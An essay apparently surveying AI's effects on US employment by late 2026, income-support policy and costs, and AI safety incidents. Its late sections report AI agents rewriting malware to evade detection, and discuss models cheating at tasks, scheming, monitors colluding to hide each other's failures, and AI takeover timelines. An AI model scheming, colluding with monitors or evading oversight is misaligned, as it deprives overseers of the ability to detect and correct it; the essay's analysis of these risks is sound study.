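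The best-known study of young workers is *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), by Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen, which uses records from the payroll company ADP. Its August 2026 revision, which they summarise in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, compares people aged 22 to 25 in occupations with high and low exposure to AI. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment fell by about 11 per cent in the high-exposure group and grew by about 10 per cent in the low-exposure group. The high-exposure group is therefore 19 per cent smaller than if it had kept pace with the other, up from 15 per cent a year earlier. Experienced workers show no such gap.

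Some of the evidence suggests that AI is a cause. The losses are largest in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks, while employment is flat or rising where AI mainly assists workers. The gap also kept widening long after interest rates peaked. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that the gap shrinks when they account for education, that some of the divergence began before people used generative AI widely, and that the pattern is weaker in national surveys. They call their results descriptive and do not claim to have measured AI's effect.

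Attempts to check the finding have given mixed results. *How Much Labour Displacement Do the Null Results on Generative AI Rule Out?* (Meng and Chen, 2026) reviews many of them. Tucker, using US government records, found a 12.4 per cent decline for exposed workers aged 22 to 24 and attributed up to a quarter of it to monetary policy. Meng and Chen point out that similar declines appeared around the recessions of 2001 and 2008, before generative AI existed. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (2026) reports that the recent weakness began before ChatGPT was released.

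However, in a Danish study described in *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026), Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked a survey of chatbot use to official records and found effects on earnings and hours very close to zero, even though workplaces had reorganised tasks. Studies also disagree about whether AI mainly affects employment or pay. Brynjolfsson and colleagues see the adjustment mainly in employment. *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026), written for the investment firm Apollo, finds slower real wage growth in exposed occupations and no detectable effect on employment.

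Studies that find AI has had no effect on employment are weak reassurance while AI still does so little of the work, because any effect would probably be too small to detect reliably. Meng and Chen note that American workers used generative AI for only 4.1 to 6.3 per cent of their hours between late 2024 and mid-2026, and reported saving 1.4 to 2.2 per cent of their working time. They tested whether the data could rule out the extreme possibility that all the saved time became lost employment, which would give a value of 0.36 on their scale. Two leading comparisons could not rule it out, because they are compatible with values up to 0.39 and 0.45. This does not show that anyone lost a job because of the saved time.

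The wider economy was not in recession at the end of 2026. Employers cut 6,000 jobs in November, when economists had expected them to add more than 90,000. But unemployment was 4.0 per cent, down from 4.5 per cent a year earlier, according to *What the latest jobs report means for workers in 2027* (Carbonaro, 2026). Average hourly pay had risen by 3.0 per cent in a year, but prices had risen faster.

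Low unemployment can hide a problem if people stop looking for work, and Rainey reports that the labour force had shrunk by a million in a year. An ageing population and lower immigration explain some of the decline. The share of all people aged 25 to 54 who have a job is a better check, and Berger (2026), in *BLS Jobs Report Recap (November)*, reports that it was unchanged at 80.7 per cent. That share gives no sign of mass displacement, but it leaves out most of the 22- to 25-year-olds, for whom the evidence of harm is strongest.

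### Anthropic's economic scenarios

Korinek has also worked with economists at Anthropic on scenarios for the United States in 2030. They divide workers into cognitive workers, such as managers, professionals, sales staff and office workers, and everyone else. AI directly affects only the cognitive group. People who lose cognitive jobs look for work, often in the other group, and the search takes time. The scenarios differ in how capable AI becomes, how widely firms use it, how much it automates work rather than assisting workers, and how many new tasks it creates. The scenarios are not forecasts and have no probabilities attached.

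| United States in 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all work tasks that AI affects in practice | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| New human tasks for each task automated | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Output, compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Annual growth | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Cognitive wages, compared with no AI | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Other wages, compared with no AI | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
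| Unemployment among cognitive workers | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |
| Unemployment among all workers | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
| Workers' share of national income | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |

In the extreme scenario, unemployment is higher than at its worst after the 2008 crash, while output grows faster than any large economy's ever has. Under a definition based only on output, this would not be a recession. Compared with a world without AI, total income from work is almost unchanged, but cognitive workers as a group earn 31 per cent less, so an office manager might lose her home even though an electrician would do very well. Income from capital is 81 per cent higher.

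The model leaves out the mechanism that could turn this job shock into a recession. Lost income does not reduce demand for what other firms sell, and there are no financial crises. Korinek and colleagues acknowledge these omissions. The extreme scenario therefore overstates output if spending falls sharply, though it also leaves out any government response. The model also assumes no rapid progress in robotics, which is why manual workers gain so much.

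Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* reports that outside economists who read a draft disagreed about which of its scenarios were realistic. Some saw the extreme case as a thought experiment, while others thought the modest one understated effects already visible in the data. Some doubted that employment in exposed occupations would shrink at all. Anthropic sells AI, but it is unclear whether this gives it more reason to overstate or understate the effects, since the scenarios advertise AI's power as well as its dangers.

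Views also differ inside the company. In June 2026, Amodei argued that lasting job loss might be "an intrinsic property of the technology" (Fortune, 2026). Peter McCrory, an Anthropic economist and a co-author of the scenarios, wrote that AI had not yet had a significant impact on the US labour market. Both could be right, because Amodei was describing the future rather than the current labour market.

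### Which grade the United States has reached

At the end of 2026, the United States was probably in the early stage of a sectoral job shock, mainly affecting young people entering office work. AI probably contributed, because the job losses track how people use it and interest rates alone don't explain the pattern well. How much it contributed is still uncertain, and a reasonable economist could put its share close to zero. The evidence against a recession is much stronger.

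A calm economy now is little help in predicting which scenario will follow. In Korinek and colleagues' model, all the scenarios start from the same point in mid-2026 and diverge almost entirely after 2027, so the 2026 data would look much the same in any of them. A shock can also begin with a hiring freeze, which is less noticeable than layoffs. Firms can shrink for a year or two as people retire or leave, and they start layoffs only when that is too slow.

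The shock would be spreading if experienced workers began to lose their jobs, or if displaced office workers took much longer to find new ones. A recession would become likely if spending also fell in the cities where those workers live. Employment figures can't be used to predict a financial bust, because employment usually doesn't fall much until credit fails. The danger of a bust depends on how much AI companies and datacentre owners have borrowed, who lent the money, and how much the lenders could afford to lose.

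## Protecting incomes and demand through a shock

A government that replaces lost pay quickly enough can stop a job shock from becoming a recession, because people who lose their jobs can keep buying what other firms sell. Existing benefits and interest rates can respond within weeks. New programmes take months or years to set up, and most people would need decades to save enough to live on.

### Unemployment insurance and interest rates

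Unemployment insurance pays people part of their old wage after they lose a job, for up to 26 weeks in most US states. Peter Ganong and Pascal Noel (2019), in *Consumer Spending during Unemployment*, used bank records to find that households cut spending by about 6 per cent when they lost a job, and by another 12 per cent when the benefits ran out. Anthropic (2026), in a policy framework for job displacement, makes longer benefits its main response to unemployment of around 10 per cent. It cites evidence that extensions in the 2008 recession and the pandemic did little to discourage people from looking for work.

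Unemployment insurance is poorly suited to the current shock because employers have mostly stopped hiring rather than laid people off, and graduates who never find a first job usually can't claim it. The campaign group NELP points out that most jobless Americans aren't eligible for unemployment benefits.

Delivery is another weakness of unemployment insurance. In March 2020 Congress added a flat $600 a week to everyone's unemployment benefits, because many states' old computers could not calculate a top-up to match each person's lost wages. Most recipients received more than they had earned at work. Some states took months to pay extended benefits, and the Government Accountability Office later estimated that fraudsters took $100 billion to $135 billion. By contrast, the federal tax authority, which already had people's bank details, sent more than 80 million relief payments within about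 three weeks. Modernising the state systems before a shock would help however severe the shock turned out to be.

A central bank can cut interest rates in a day, which makes loans cheaper and encourages spending, but the full effect takes a year or more. The Federal Reserve cut its main rate from 5.25 per cent to almost zero between September 2007 and December 2008, and unemployment still reached 10 per cent. Central banks can't direct the benefit of lower rates to people who lost work, and lower rates also make it cheaper for firms to borrow for automation. Rate cuts are harder to justify when prices are already rising faster than pay, as they were in late 2026.

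### Getting people back into work

Wage insurance pays part of the difference when a displaced worker accepts a lower-paid job. The United States tried it for people aged 50 or over who had lost jobs to foreign competition, covering half the gap between their old and new pay, up to $10,000 over two years. Anthropic cites evidence that the programme paid for itself, because people returned to work sooner, claimed less in benefits and paid more income tax. Studies in Canada and Germany were less encouraging. Congress let the American programme lapse in 2022, so reviving it would take new legislation.

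In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei favours wage insurance because it encourages people to start a new career even when the first job pays less than their old one. But it pays only people who find new work, so an analyst who loses an $80,000 job gets nothing from it if AI is also taking the $50,000 jobs she could have moved to.

Retraining has a mixed record. Benjamin Hyman (2018), in *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?*, compared workers whose applications for trade-related retraining went to lenient or strict officials. Those who got help earned about $50,000 more over ten years, but their yearly advantage had disappeared by the end. Short courses for particular local vacancies have done better, raising earnings by 12 to 34 per cent in randomised trials reviewed by Lawrence Katz and colleagues (2022). These courses screen their applicants and depend on employers with posts to fill,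 so a programme that works for 500 medical technicians in a city might fail for 50,000.

Senator Mark Kelly's *Make AI Work for Americans Act* (2026) would make the AI industry pay for training and a stronger safety net. The columnist Robb, in *Mark Kelly's government-heavy approach to AI*, objects that the federal government trains workers badly and that Kelly does not say who would decide how to spend the money. A cheaper measure is to make licensed occupations easier to enter, for example by having states recognise each other's licences. About 24 per cent of American workers hold a licence or certificate.

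Governments can also create jobs directly. In the winter of 1933–34, the Civil Works Administration hired about four million Americans in roughly two months. Representative Greg Casar's *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026) proposes a modern version that would fund work in housing, infrastructure, child care and elder care. Public jobs can start quickly if local bodies have projects ready, but many displaced office workers would need training first.

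### Payments that start automatically

Legislators can decide in advance that payments will start when an indicator reaches a set level. Congress created one such programme, Extended Benefits, in 1970. In states that have adopted its broader trigger, the unemployed get 13 more weeks of benefits when unemployment reaches 6.5 per cent and is well above its level in an earlier year. Anthropic criticises the triggers as late and uneven, and Congress has repeatedly had to supplement the programme with emergency extensions.

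*Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears* (Blake, 2026) describes a bill that Senator Ron Wyden introduced in October. It would let unemployment benefits last 52 weeks once the unemployment rate reached 8.5 per cent. It would also support people outside the insurance system, such as gig workers, through a "jobseeker's allowance", and give people who lost jobs to technology up to 26 more weeks of support while they retrained. States need time to adapt even after such a bill passes. Wyden's similar bill of July 2025 would have given them until January 2027, according to BillTrack50.

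The trigger for emergency payments can matter as much as their size. The economist Claudia Sahm proposed in 2019 that the government should send people money when the three-month average unemployment rate rises half a percentage point above its low for the previous year. Suppose unemployment starts at 4 per cent and rises by 0.3 points a month. Sahm's trigger would start payments in the third month, but a trigger set at 8.5 per cent would not start them until the fifteenth. By then, anyone who lost a job in the first nine months and was still out of work would have used up 26 weeks of unemployment benefits.

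Neither trigger would have started payments in late 2026, because unemployment had fallen over the year even as white-collar employment shrank. In Korinek and colleagues' "substantial" scenario, unemployment is only 4.6 per cent in 2030, although workers' share of national income has dropped. Anthropic therefore wants governments to watch wages, underemployment and the number of people in the labour force too. *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that a bipartisan group of senators has proposed better federal tracking of layoffs in which AI is a substantial factor. That would help researchers, but payments shouldn't depend on it, because employers can hide or exaggerate AI's role and a family that has lost its income needs money whatever the cause.

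### What it would cost the United States

Paying ten million displaced workers $40,000 a year each would cost $400 billion annually. US output is about $32 trillion and federal revenue roughly $5.5 trillion, so the payments would equal 1.3 per cent of output or 7 per cent of revenue. The government would also lose the payroll tax on those workers' wages. If each had earned $70,000, taxed at 15.3 per cent, the loss would be another $107 billion a year.

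| Case | Payments | Payroll tax lost | Total | Share of output | Share of federal revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million displaced | $400bn | $107bn | $507bn | 1.6% | 9% |
| 30 million displaced | $1,200bn | $321bn | $1,521bn | 4.8% | 28% |
| 30 million displaced, and everyone else's pay falls by 10% | $1,200bn | $469bn | $1,669bn | 5.2% | 30% |

The United States could afford the first case for years, with modest tax rises or cuts elsewhere. The last case would cost about as much as Social Security, the national pension system, and would nearly double a federal deficit already close to 6 per cent of output. The country borrowed on that scale during the pandemic, but only for two years.

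These totals leave out lost income tax, which would raise them. They also depend on officials being able to tell who lost work to AI. Otherwise, the government would also have to pay the nearly seven million Americans who are unemployed in ordinary times, which would add about $270 billion. A lower payment would save money but protect less spending. The example payment of $40,000 a year, or $770 a week, is well above what state unemployment insurance typically pays.

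### Shares in the AI economy

If displacement lasts, people will need income that doesn't depend on a job, and one source is capital. A 2025 tax law created investment accounts for children, known as Trump accounts, into which the government puts $1,000 for each American child born from 2025 to 2028. At a return of 5 per cent a year after inflation, that deposit grows to about $2,400 in 18 years, while a person would need $800,000 to receive $40,000 a year. Anthropic wants to extend the accounts to young adults and to workers in exposed occupations, and to put shares in AI companies into them. It accepts that the accounts grow too slowly to help people who lose work soon.

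The government could move faster by taking shares itself. Senator Bernie Sanders' *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* proposes a one-time 50 per cent tax on the stock of the largest AI companies, with the shares going into a public fund. Fortune (2026) reports that Sanders expects a 5 per cent dividend, enough to pay every American $1,000 a year. The total, $350 billion, would almost cover the ten million displaced workers in the costed example, but if the fund divides it equally among all Americans, each of those workers would get only $1,000 a year.

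OpenAI offered the government a 5 per cent stake, worth about $42.6 billion, and wanted other AI companies to do the same, according to American Companies' *OpenAI Proposes 5% Stake for Federal AI Fund*. Under Sanders's dividend assumption, this stake would pay each American about $6 a year. The payment may be even smaller, because Robb expects AI developers to reinvest their profits for a very long time. A fund could sell shares to raise cash, but it would then receive less of any future gains.

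Alaska has run the best-known fund of this kind since 1976, using oil revenue. It held over $89 billion and paid each resident $1,000 in 2025, according to a summary of Sanders's bill, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*. Even with about $120,000 in assets per resident, the fund pays a dividend that replaces only a small part of a wage. Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu (2022) found that the payments had no effect on overall employment in Alaska, though part-time work rose. In 2016 the governor halved the dividend to help close a budget gap, so a public fund does not guarantee a stable income.

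A government that owns AI shares also has mixed motives. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) points out that the government would gain a financial interest in decisions about whether to limit a model's release. In *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, Zuckerman (2026) suspects that AI companies want a public fund partly as insurance against regulation. Oversight is weak too. During the 2008 financial crisis, a special inspector general oversaw the government's shareholdings, but Fortune (2026) reports that nobody does this for today's federal portfolio, which includes 10 per cent of the chipmaker Intel.

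A public fund that held AI shares would protect people well if AI succeeds and replaces workers, because profits would rise as wages fell. But in an AI bust, the fund would lose value just as unemployment rose. It would be safer if it also held shares in other industries and countries.

### Taxes and a basic income

New taxes could replace the revenue that governments lose when income moves from workers to owners. Casar's bill would tax large AI companies on their revenue or on the value of the tokens they sell, whichever raises more. Tokens are fragments of text that models read and write. Osmonbekov reports starting rates of 2 per cent for tokens and 3 per cent for revenue, which would rise with unemployment. Amodei has also suggested a 3 per cent tax on revenue from the use of models. A 3 per cent tax would raise $400 billion only if AI revenue reached about $13 trillion, or more than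 40 per cent of US output. Small taxes on AI sales could therefore fund worker training, but not income support for millions of people.

Another difficulty with taxing tokens is that revenue can fall even as use grows. If the price of tokens falls by 90 per cent in a year and use grows eightfold, a tax on their value raises 20 per cent less. Companies can also avoid buying tokens by running a freely available model themselves. Casar's bill would tax such a company if it used the model to reduce workforce costs, but tax officials would struggle to prove that it had done so.

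Wyden would tax datacentre operators and withdraw some of their tax breaks. Datacentres are hard to hide, though companies can build new ones abroad. Broader taxes on profits and capital gains are more promising because they also reach the banks and retailers that profit from using AI. The Decoder reports that OpenAI has proposed higher capital gains taxes for top earners and corporate taxes on AI earnings.

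A basic income would pay every adult, whether or not they work. At $1,000 a month for about 270 million American adults, it would cost $3.2 trillion a year, which is a tenth of output and nearly 60 per cent of federal revenue. A displaced worker who had earned $40,000 a year would get $12,000, less than a third of their former pay. Governments could start it quickly, as the pandemic payments showed, but they would need large new taxes to keep it going.

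One large American trial gave 1,000 people on low incomes $1,000 a month for three years. Eva Vivalt and colleagues (2024) found that recipients worked one to two hours a week less than a comparison group that received $50 a month. Finland paid 2,000 unemployed people €560 a month in 2017 and 2018, and they worked about six days more in the second year than other unemployed people, although a change in benefit rules that year complicates the comparison. These results make it unlikely that modest payments would cause people to abandon work. No trial has tested a permanent income for a whole country, the taxes to fund it, or its effects when jobs are disappearing.

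Anthropic suggests gradually moving unemployment benefits away from each person's old wage and towards a common minimum as displacement lasts longer. Unemployment insurance would come to resemble a basic income for people without work, at a fraction of the cost of paying everyone.

By late 2026, Congress had enacted the children's accounts but none of the larger schemes, including the bills from Wyden, Casar, Kelly and Sanders. Blake thinks Wyden's bill is unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Senate. Public ownership has some support in both parties. Tom's Hardware's *Bernie Sanders files bill proposing 50% public ownership of US AI firms* reports that Vice President Vance has said Trump favours giving Americans a stake in AI companies, but in June 2026 the government had no legal mechanism for doing so.

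### Whether growth would pay for it

Many people in the AI industry expect growth to solve the funding problem. Amodei thinks fast growth should create the tax base for shared prosperity. Barak writes in *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* that growth could also cut the deficit.

The federal government now collects about 17 per cent of output. At that rate, output would have to rise by about 9 per cent to cover the $507 billion cost of displacing ten million workers. If all the extra output went to profits and the government collected only 10 per cent of them, output would have to rise by 16 per cent. With 30 million displaced, the required increases would be 28 and 48 per cent. In Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, output rises enough to cover the payments. It is 32 per cent higher than without AI, unemployment rises by about 13 million people, and even a 10 per cent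 tax on the extra output would raise almost twice what the payments cost. In their "substantial" scenario, output is 8 per cent higher, which would fund payments to only a few million people.

The argument is much weaker if the profits escape tax. Thomas Tørsløv, Ludvig Wier and Gabriel Zucman (2023) estimated that multinationals move 36 per cent of the profits they earn abroad to tax havens. Tax on profits also comes late. The 2025 tax law lets companies deduct the full cost of new equipment immediately, so a firm that keeps building datacentres can owe little tax for years. Shareholders pay capital gains tax only when they sell.

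Job losses could therefore arrive well before the revenue. If the gap lasted three years, the government would have to borrow about $1.5 trillion (5 per cent of output) to support ten million displaced workers, or about $4.6 trillion (14 per cent) to support 30 million. The United States could probably borrow either amount, but Anthropic warns that high deficits and recent inflation may leave it less room to borrow than in past recessions. Inflation would be less of a danger than in the pandemic if AI were producing what the displaced workers used to make, because there would be more goods for people to buy.

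The money also has to reach people, which is a political problem. *AI and the Transition Paradox*, by Sterri, argues that workers won welfare states largely because they could strike and governments feared revolt. Workers replaced by AI lose that power just when they need new institutions, and a government with falling revenue may cut spending instead of creating them. Barak thinks voters would force a response, but his view relies on elections alone.

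Governments have responded generously to some economic shocks and weakly to others. In March 2020 Congress passed a relief package of about $2 trillion within weeks, although the people who had lost work could hardly threaten to strike. But that shock was sudden and hit every district. Competition from China hurt particular places over many years, and the response was small. Autor, Dorn and Hanson found that for each extra $1,000 of Chinese imports per worker, government transfers rose by about $58 per person, far less than households lost in earnings. A slow AI shock that mainly hurts young office workers would be more like the competition from China. That is a strong reason to pass a law early that triggers payments automatically. A future legislature could still repeal the law, but the payments would go out unless it did.

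### Countries that host no AI companies

A country can lose jobs to AI while the profits go abroad. The Philippines earned about $38 billion in 2024 from call centres and other outsourced office work, which employed about 1.8 million people. If foreign clients replaced a quarter of that work with AI, the country would lose almost $10 billion a year in export income. The new profits would mostly go to the clients and their AI suppliers, whom the Philippine government can barely tax.

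A government can tax the AI services that its residents buy. The Philippines charges 12 per cent value-added tax on foreign digital services, so $5 billion of spending on foreign AI services would raise $600 million. A special tax on large technology companies could raise more but might provoke retaliation. Canada dropped its digital services tax in June 2025 after President Trump broke off trade talks over it.

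Borrowing is also harder for such a country. Lower exports tend to weaken its currency, which makes foreign debts more expensive to repay. Many governments would struggle to deliver the money even if they had it, because only 52 per cent of the world's people have any social protection, according to figures Anthropic cites. But a poor country can build a payment system quickly. In April 2020 Togo launched a scheme that paid informal workers through their mobile phones and reached about half a million people within weeks.

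South Korea doesn't lead in frontier models, but it is in a stronger position because its companies make the memory chips that AI needs. 鲍 reports in *美国版“AI全民红利* that Kim Yong-beom, a senior presidential official, has suggested a "citizen dividend" from exceptional AI profits. Countries with savings but no such industry could buy AI shares abroad, as Norway's oil fund does, and receive some of the profits that replace their workers' wages. The poorest countries have few savings to invest and would need outside help.

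Amodei proposes that democracies coordinate their economic support, because unemployment in one country can spread to others through trade. He would share AI's benefits within a coalition of countries that accept its rules on security and civil liberties. A country that lost its outsourcing industry but stayed outside the coalition would not be entitled to that help, even if the companies that replaced its workers were based in a member state.

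## Preventing major safety incidents and limiting their damage

A major safety incident can do most of its harm in a day, so the response depends on what people prepared beforehand. Governments have more time to respond to a job shock, which takes months to spread.

Major safety incidents can come from misuse, failures in high-stakes use, or loss of control. Misuse means using AI to do harm on purpose, for example to break into a power company's computers or make a virus more contagious. A failure in high-stakes use causes unintended harm because people rely on AI for something it gets wrong, such as the dose of a drug or the identity of a military target. One incident can combine these causes. For example, if a criminal tricks a hospital's AI agent into deleting patient records, the criminal has misused AI and the hospital's system has also failed.

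### How a limited incident can derail the transition

One accident can end a service even if the technology is safer than what it replaces. In 2018 a self-driving test car owned by Uber killed a pedestrian in Arizona, and the company later gave up its self-driving programme. General Motors' Cruise lost its San Francisco robotaxi service after a single accident in 2023. In both cases the damage stayed mostly with the companies, and their rival Waymo kept expanding. In *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, Albergotti (2026) expects people to judge deaths from automation differently from deaths caused by humans, even if automated systems prove safer overall.

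Panic does more harm when it leads to rules for every AI system at once. In *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, Barak worries about wild swings between rapid deployment and restriction. In the worst case, a backlash would block some of the most beneficial uses, such as health care, while governments rushed to deploy autonomous weapons.

A government that doesn't know who attacked it may retaliate against the wrong party. Investigators used to treat a sophisticated cyberattack as a sign that a government was behind it. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that this sign is no longer reliable, because individuals with AI can run campaigns that needed many skilled operators a year earlier. A government that lost its power grid to a cyberattack during a crisis might therefore strike back at a rival state for something a criminal did.

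### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that it would not make its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, generally available. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. It found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that allowed an attacker to crash any machine running the system. It also found a flaw in a line of video software that automated tests had run five million times without catching it.

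Project Glasswing gave the model to 11 partners, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. They could then repair flaws before attackers had similar tools. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in free use and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups.

Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) and found that the model's ability to exploit software flaws had jumped about seven months ahead of the previous trend. It was less sure how much the model helped in practice with finding flaws. Exploiting known flaws still matters a great deal, because publishing a fix reveals where the flaw is and many organisations take months to install the fix.

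### Misuse that Anthropic detected

Criminals and spies were already using weaker models. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that the company detected in September 2025 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. Anthropic's September 2026 threat report, which covers December 2025 to August 2026, describes lone individuals, criminal gangs and state services working in the same way. People chose the targets and reviewed the stolen data, while AI agents did much of the work in between.

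In one case, a group that Anthropic links to Russian espionage targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. Its AI agents checked whether security products could detect its malware and, if so, rewrote the malware until it went undetected. In another case, suspected affiliates of the ShinyHunters extortion gang used one stolen developer token to gain full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours.

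Anthropic also found six cases of work on conventional weapons. A group in northern Yemen used Claude to write guidance software for a rocket, which it then test-fired. The test appears to have failed, and within hours the group asked Claude why. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the group had already built a simulation toolkit that worked without Claude.

The five biology cases are harder to interpret. They involved working scientists, and Anthropic does not claim that any of them intended harm. One scientist had planned experiments to adapt bird flu to mammals, and such work could help people recognise a dangerous natural strain or create one. Anthropic's filters restricted that researcher to its weakest models, which gave mainly clerical help. In another case, the newer Opus 5 took about an hour to draft a whole grant application on how a family of viruses that includes smallpox evades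 the immune system. The filters allowed this because the stated aim was to weaken the virus.

These accounts come from Anthropic, whose product the attackers used, and outsiders can't check most of them. Anthropic's records are good evidence of what people asked Claude to do, weaker evidence of who those people were, and little evidence of what happened afterwards. Some of the most alarming details, such as the gang's claimed ability to control electric-car chargers in customers' homes, come only from the gang itself. The report also covers only misuse that Anthropic detected on its own models, so it can't show how common such misuse is.

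### The school strike in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, a missile strike destroyed an elementary school in Minab. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) puts the toll at 156 civilians, including 120 children, while other counts exceed 170. American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours using the Maven Smart System, targeting software from Palantir. US officials have told reporters that the United States carried out the school strike, but by 26 November the Pentagon had not published its findings.

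Sources disagree about what AI contributed to the strike. Albergotti's sources, who include former military officials, blame people. They say the compound was probably on a target list that analysts had built up over decades, and that the analysts missed a new wall, a separate entrance and public information about the school. On this account, AI might have prevented the strike, since even a web search would have found the school. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* cites a similar Los Angeles Times report that an analyst had noticed changes at the site years earlier, but others missed the note and the military's databases were not connected. O'Connor cites press reports that also include "an over-reliance on AI" among the causes.

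Claude's role within Maven is also uncertain. Albergotti describes it as summarising documents, whereas The Decoder cites earlier reports that it suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day. In June, Amodei said he did not know what part Claude had played in the strike, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (2026). He said the use did not breach Anthropic's policies, because a human makes the final decision.

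A human decision protects people only if the human has time to make it properly. A thousand targets in a day averages one every 86 seconds, although many people worked in parallel and had reviewed some targets in advance. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) argues that asking whether AI mistook a school for a military site is too narrow, because AI can amplify an old error it did not create. The public evidence suggests that people made the original error, but it does not show whether they would have caught it at a slower pace.

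Associated Press' *UN-backed experts cite possible U.S. war crimes in Iran strikes* (2026) reports that experts commissioned by the UN's human rights body found "reasonable grounds" to believe that the strike was a war crime. This finding doesn't depend on what the software did, and "reasonable grounds" is a lower standard than a court would need for a conviction.

### How likely loss of control is

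None of these incidents involved AI escaping human control, but some researchers think this could happen soon. In November 2026 Paul Christiano warned that AI could take over within six to twelve months, though the published summary gives no probability. In September Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the risk of human extinction within a decade above 10 per cent, though he considered current models low-risk, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81*.

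These two estimates are hard to compare. Spread evenly, a 10 per cent risk over ten years is about 1 per cent a year, but Hubinger's view of current models implies that he expects most of the risk later. An AI takeover would also not necessarily kill everyone. Mowshowitz separates several dates that people often confuse, including when human decisions can no longer change the outcome, when AI is visibly in charge, and when everyone is dead. He thinks the first could come in 2027 but considers that unlikely.

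Barak is more optimistic because he thinks current models have "bounded misalignment", meaning that a model may cheat at its own task, but a second copy assigned to catch cheating will usually try to do so. He sees little sign that models secretly pursue a goal of their own in every task, which would lead copies to cover for one another when engineers used them to check each other's work. If each of three monitors independently missed 20 per cent of problems, fewer than 1 per cent would get past all three, but adding monitors would achieve nothing if they colluded.

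Barak also points to an OpenAI model that disproved a famous conjecture in geometry. The summary of its reasoning was 125 pages long, so the model could follow a long plan, yet it used that ability on the problem it had been given. He therefore expects to see warning signs before a model could successfully take over. He does not rule out scheming in stronger models, and he wants developers to look for it throughout training, before a model becomes good at hiding it.

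The weakness in this argument is that a model good enough at scheming would leave the same evidence as an honest one. Barak accepts that tests for scheming will get harder as models become more aware of their situation. He also expects trouble if AI builds its own successors, because small errors could accumulate. Over 20 generations, misalignment would grow almost sevenfold if it rose by 10 per cent each time, and shrink to about an eighth if it fell by 10 per cent each time. He believes developers can make it shrink with enough investment, but nobody has yet shown this over many generations.

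When experts are this divided, agreeing on which observations would change people's minds is more useful than basing policy on a single probability. For example, Barak's view would become much less plausible if monitors began to hide each other's failures, or if a model pursued the same unrelated goal across many tasks.

### Testing before release

Developers test what a model can do before they decide who may use it. In an uplift trial, for example, one group of people attempts part of a dangerous task with AI and a similar group attempts it without, and the difference in their results shows how much the AI helped. Anthropic found in tests that its 2025 models fell well short of being able to meaningfully help a skilled user with dangerous biological research. The company can no longer give that assurance for its current models, as WDBO's *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* (2026)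 reports, and it has restricted many biology questions as a precaution.

A test can show that a model has a dangerous ability, but not whether anyone will use it to cause harm. Testing before release can also come too late, because a company's staff usually use a model for months before the public does. Barak calls internal research and national security the riskiest uses of AI and argues that failures there are more likely to go unnoticed, since fewer people are watching. Developers should therefore run the most important tests before they let a new model work on its successor.

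### Outside evaluators inside the companies

A company that tests its own products has a reason to be lenient. On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six METR staff access similar to that of employees. It compared them to the examiners that regulators station inside large banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports, although it can require narrow redactions. In November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. According to *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

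An evaluator who works inside a company can see how staff use unreleased models and whether they follow the company's safety rules, which an outside tester with a finished model cannot. Having evaluators work inside companies also makes findings more credible. Mowshowitz describes METR's November assessment of AI research as a report from inside Anthropic, and complains that people changed their forecasts only when METR confirmed what the companies had been saying for months.

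The comparison with bank examiners makes the companies' arrangement look stronger than it is, because bank examiners have legal authority and a bank can't dismiss them. A voluntary evaluator depends on the company's consent and may hesitate to publish something that would end the arrangement. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes to remedy this with a law that would require risk assessments, testing, audits and embedded evaluators, and would limit the speed of AI research. Six people can also examine only a small part of what a large laboratory does, so the law would need to fund many more evaluators and give them the right to choose what they inspect.

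### Staged access

Staged access means releasing a dangerous capability to trusted users first and to others later, with safeguards. After the restricted release of Mythos, Anthropic released a public model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, which sent some risky requests to a weaker model. On 6 October, Anthropic introduced three tiers of access with fewer restrictions for security professionals who qualify. The software developer Simon Willison agreed with the original restriction in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary* (2026).

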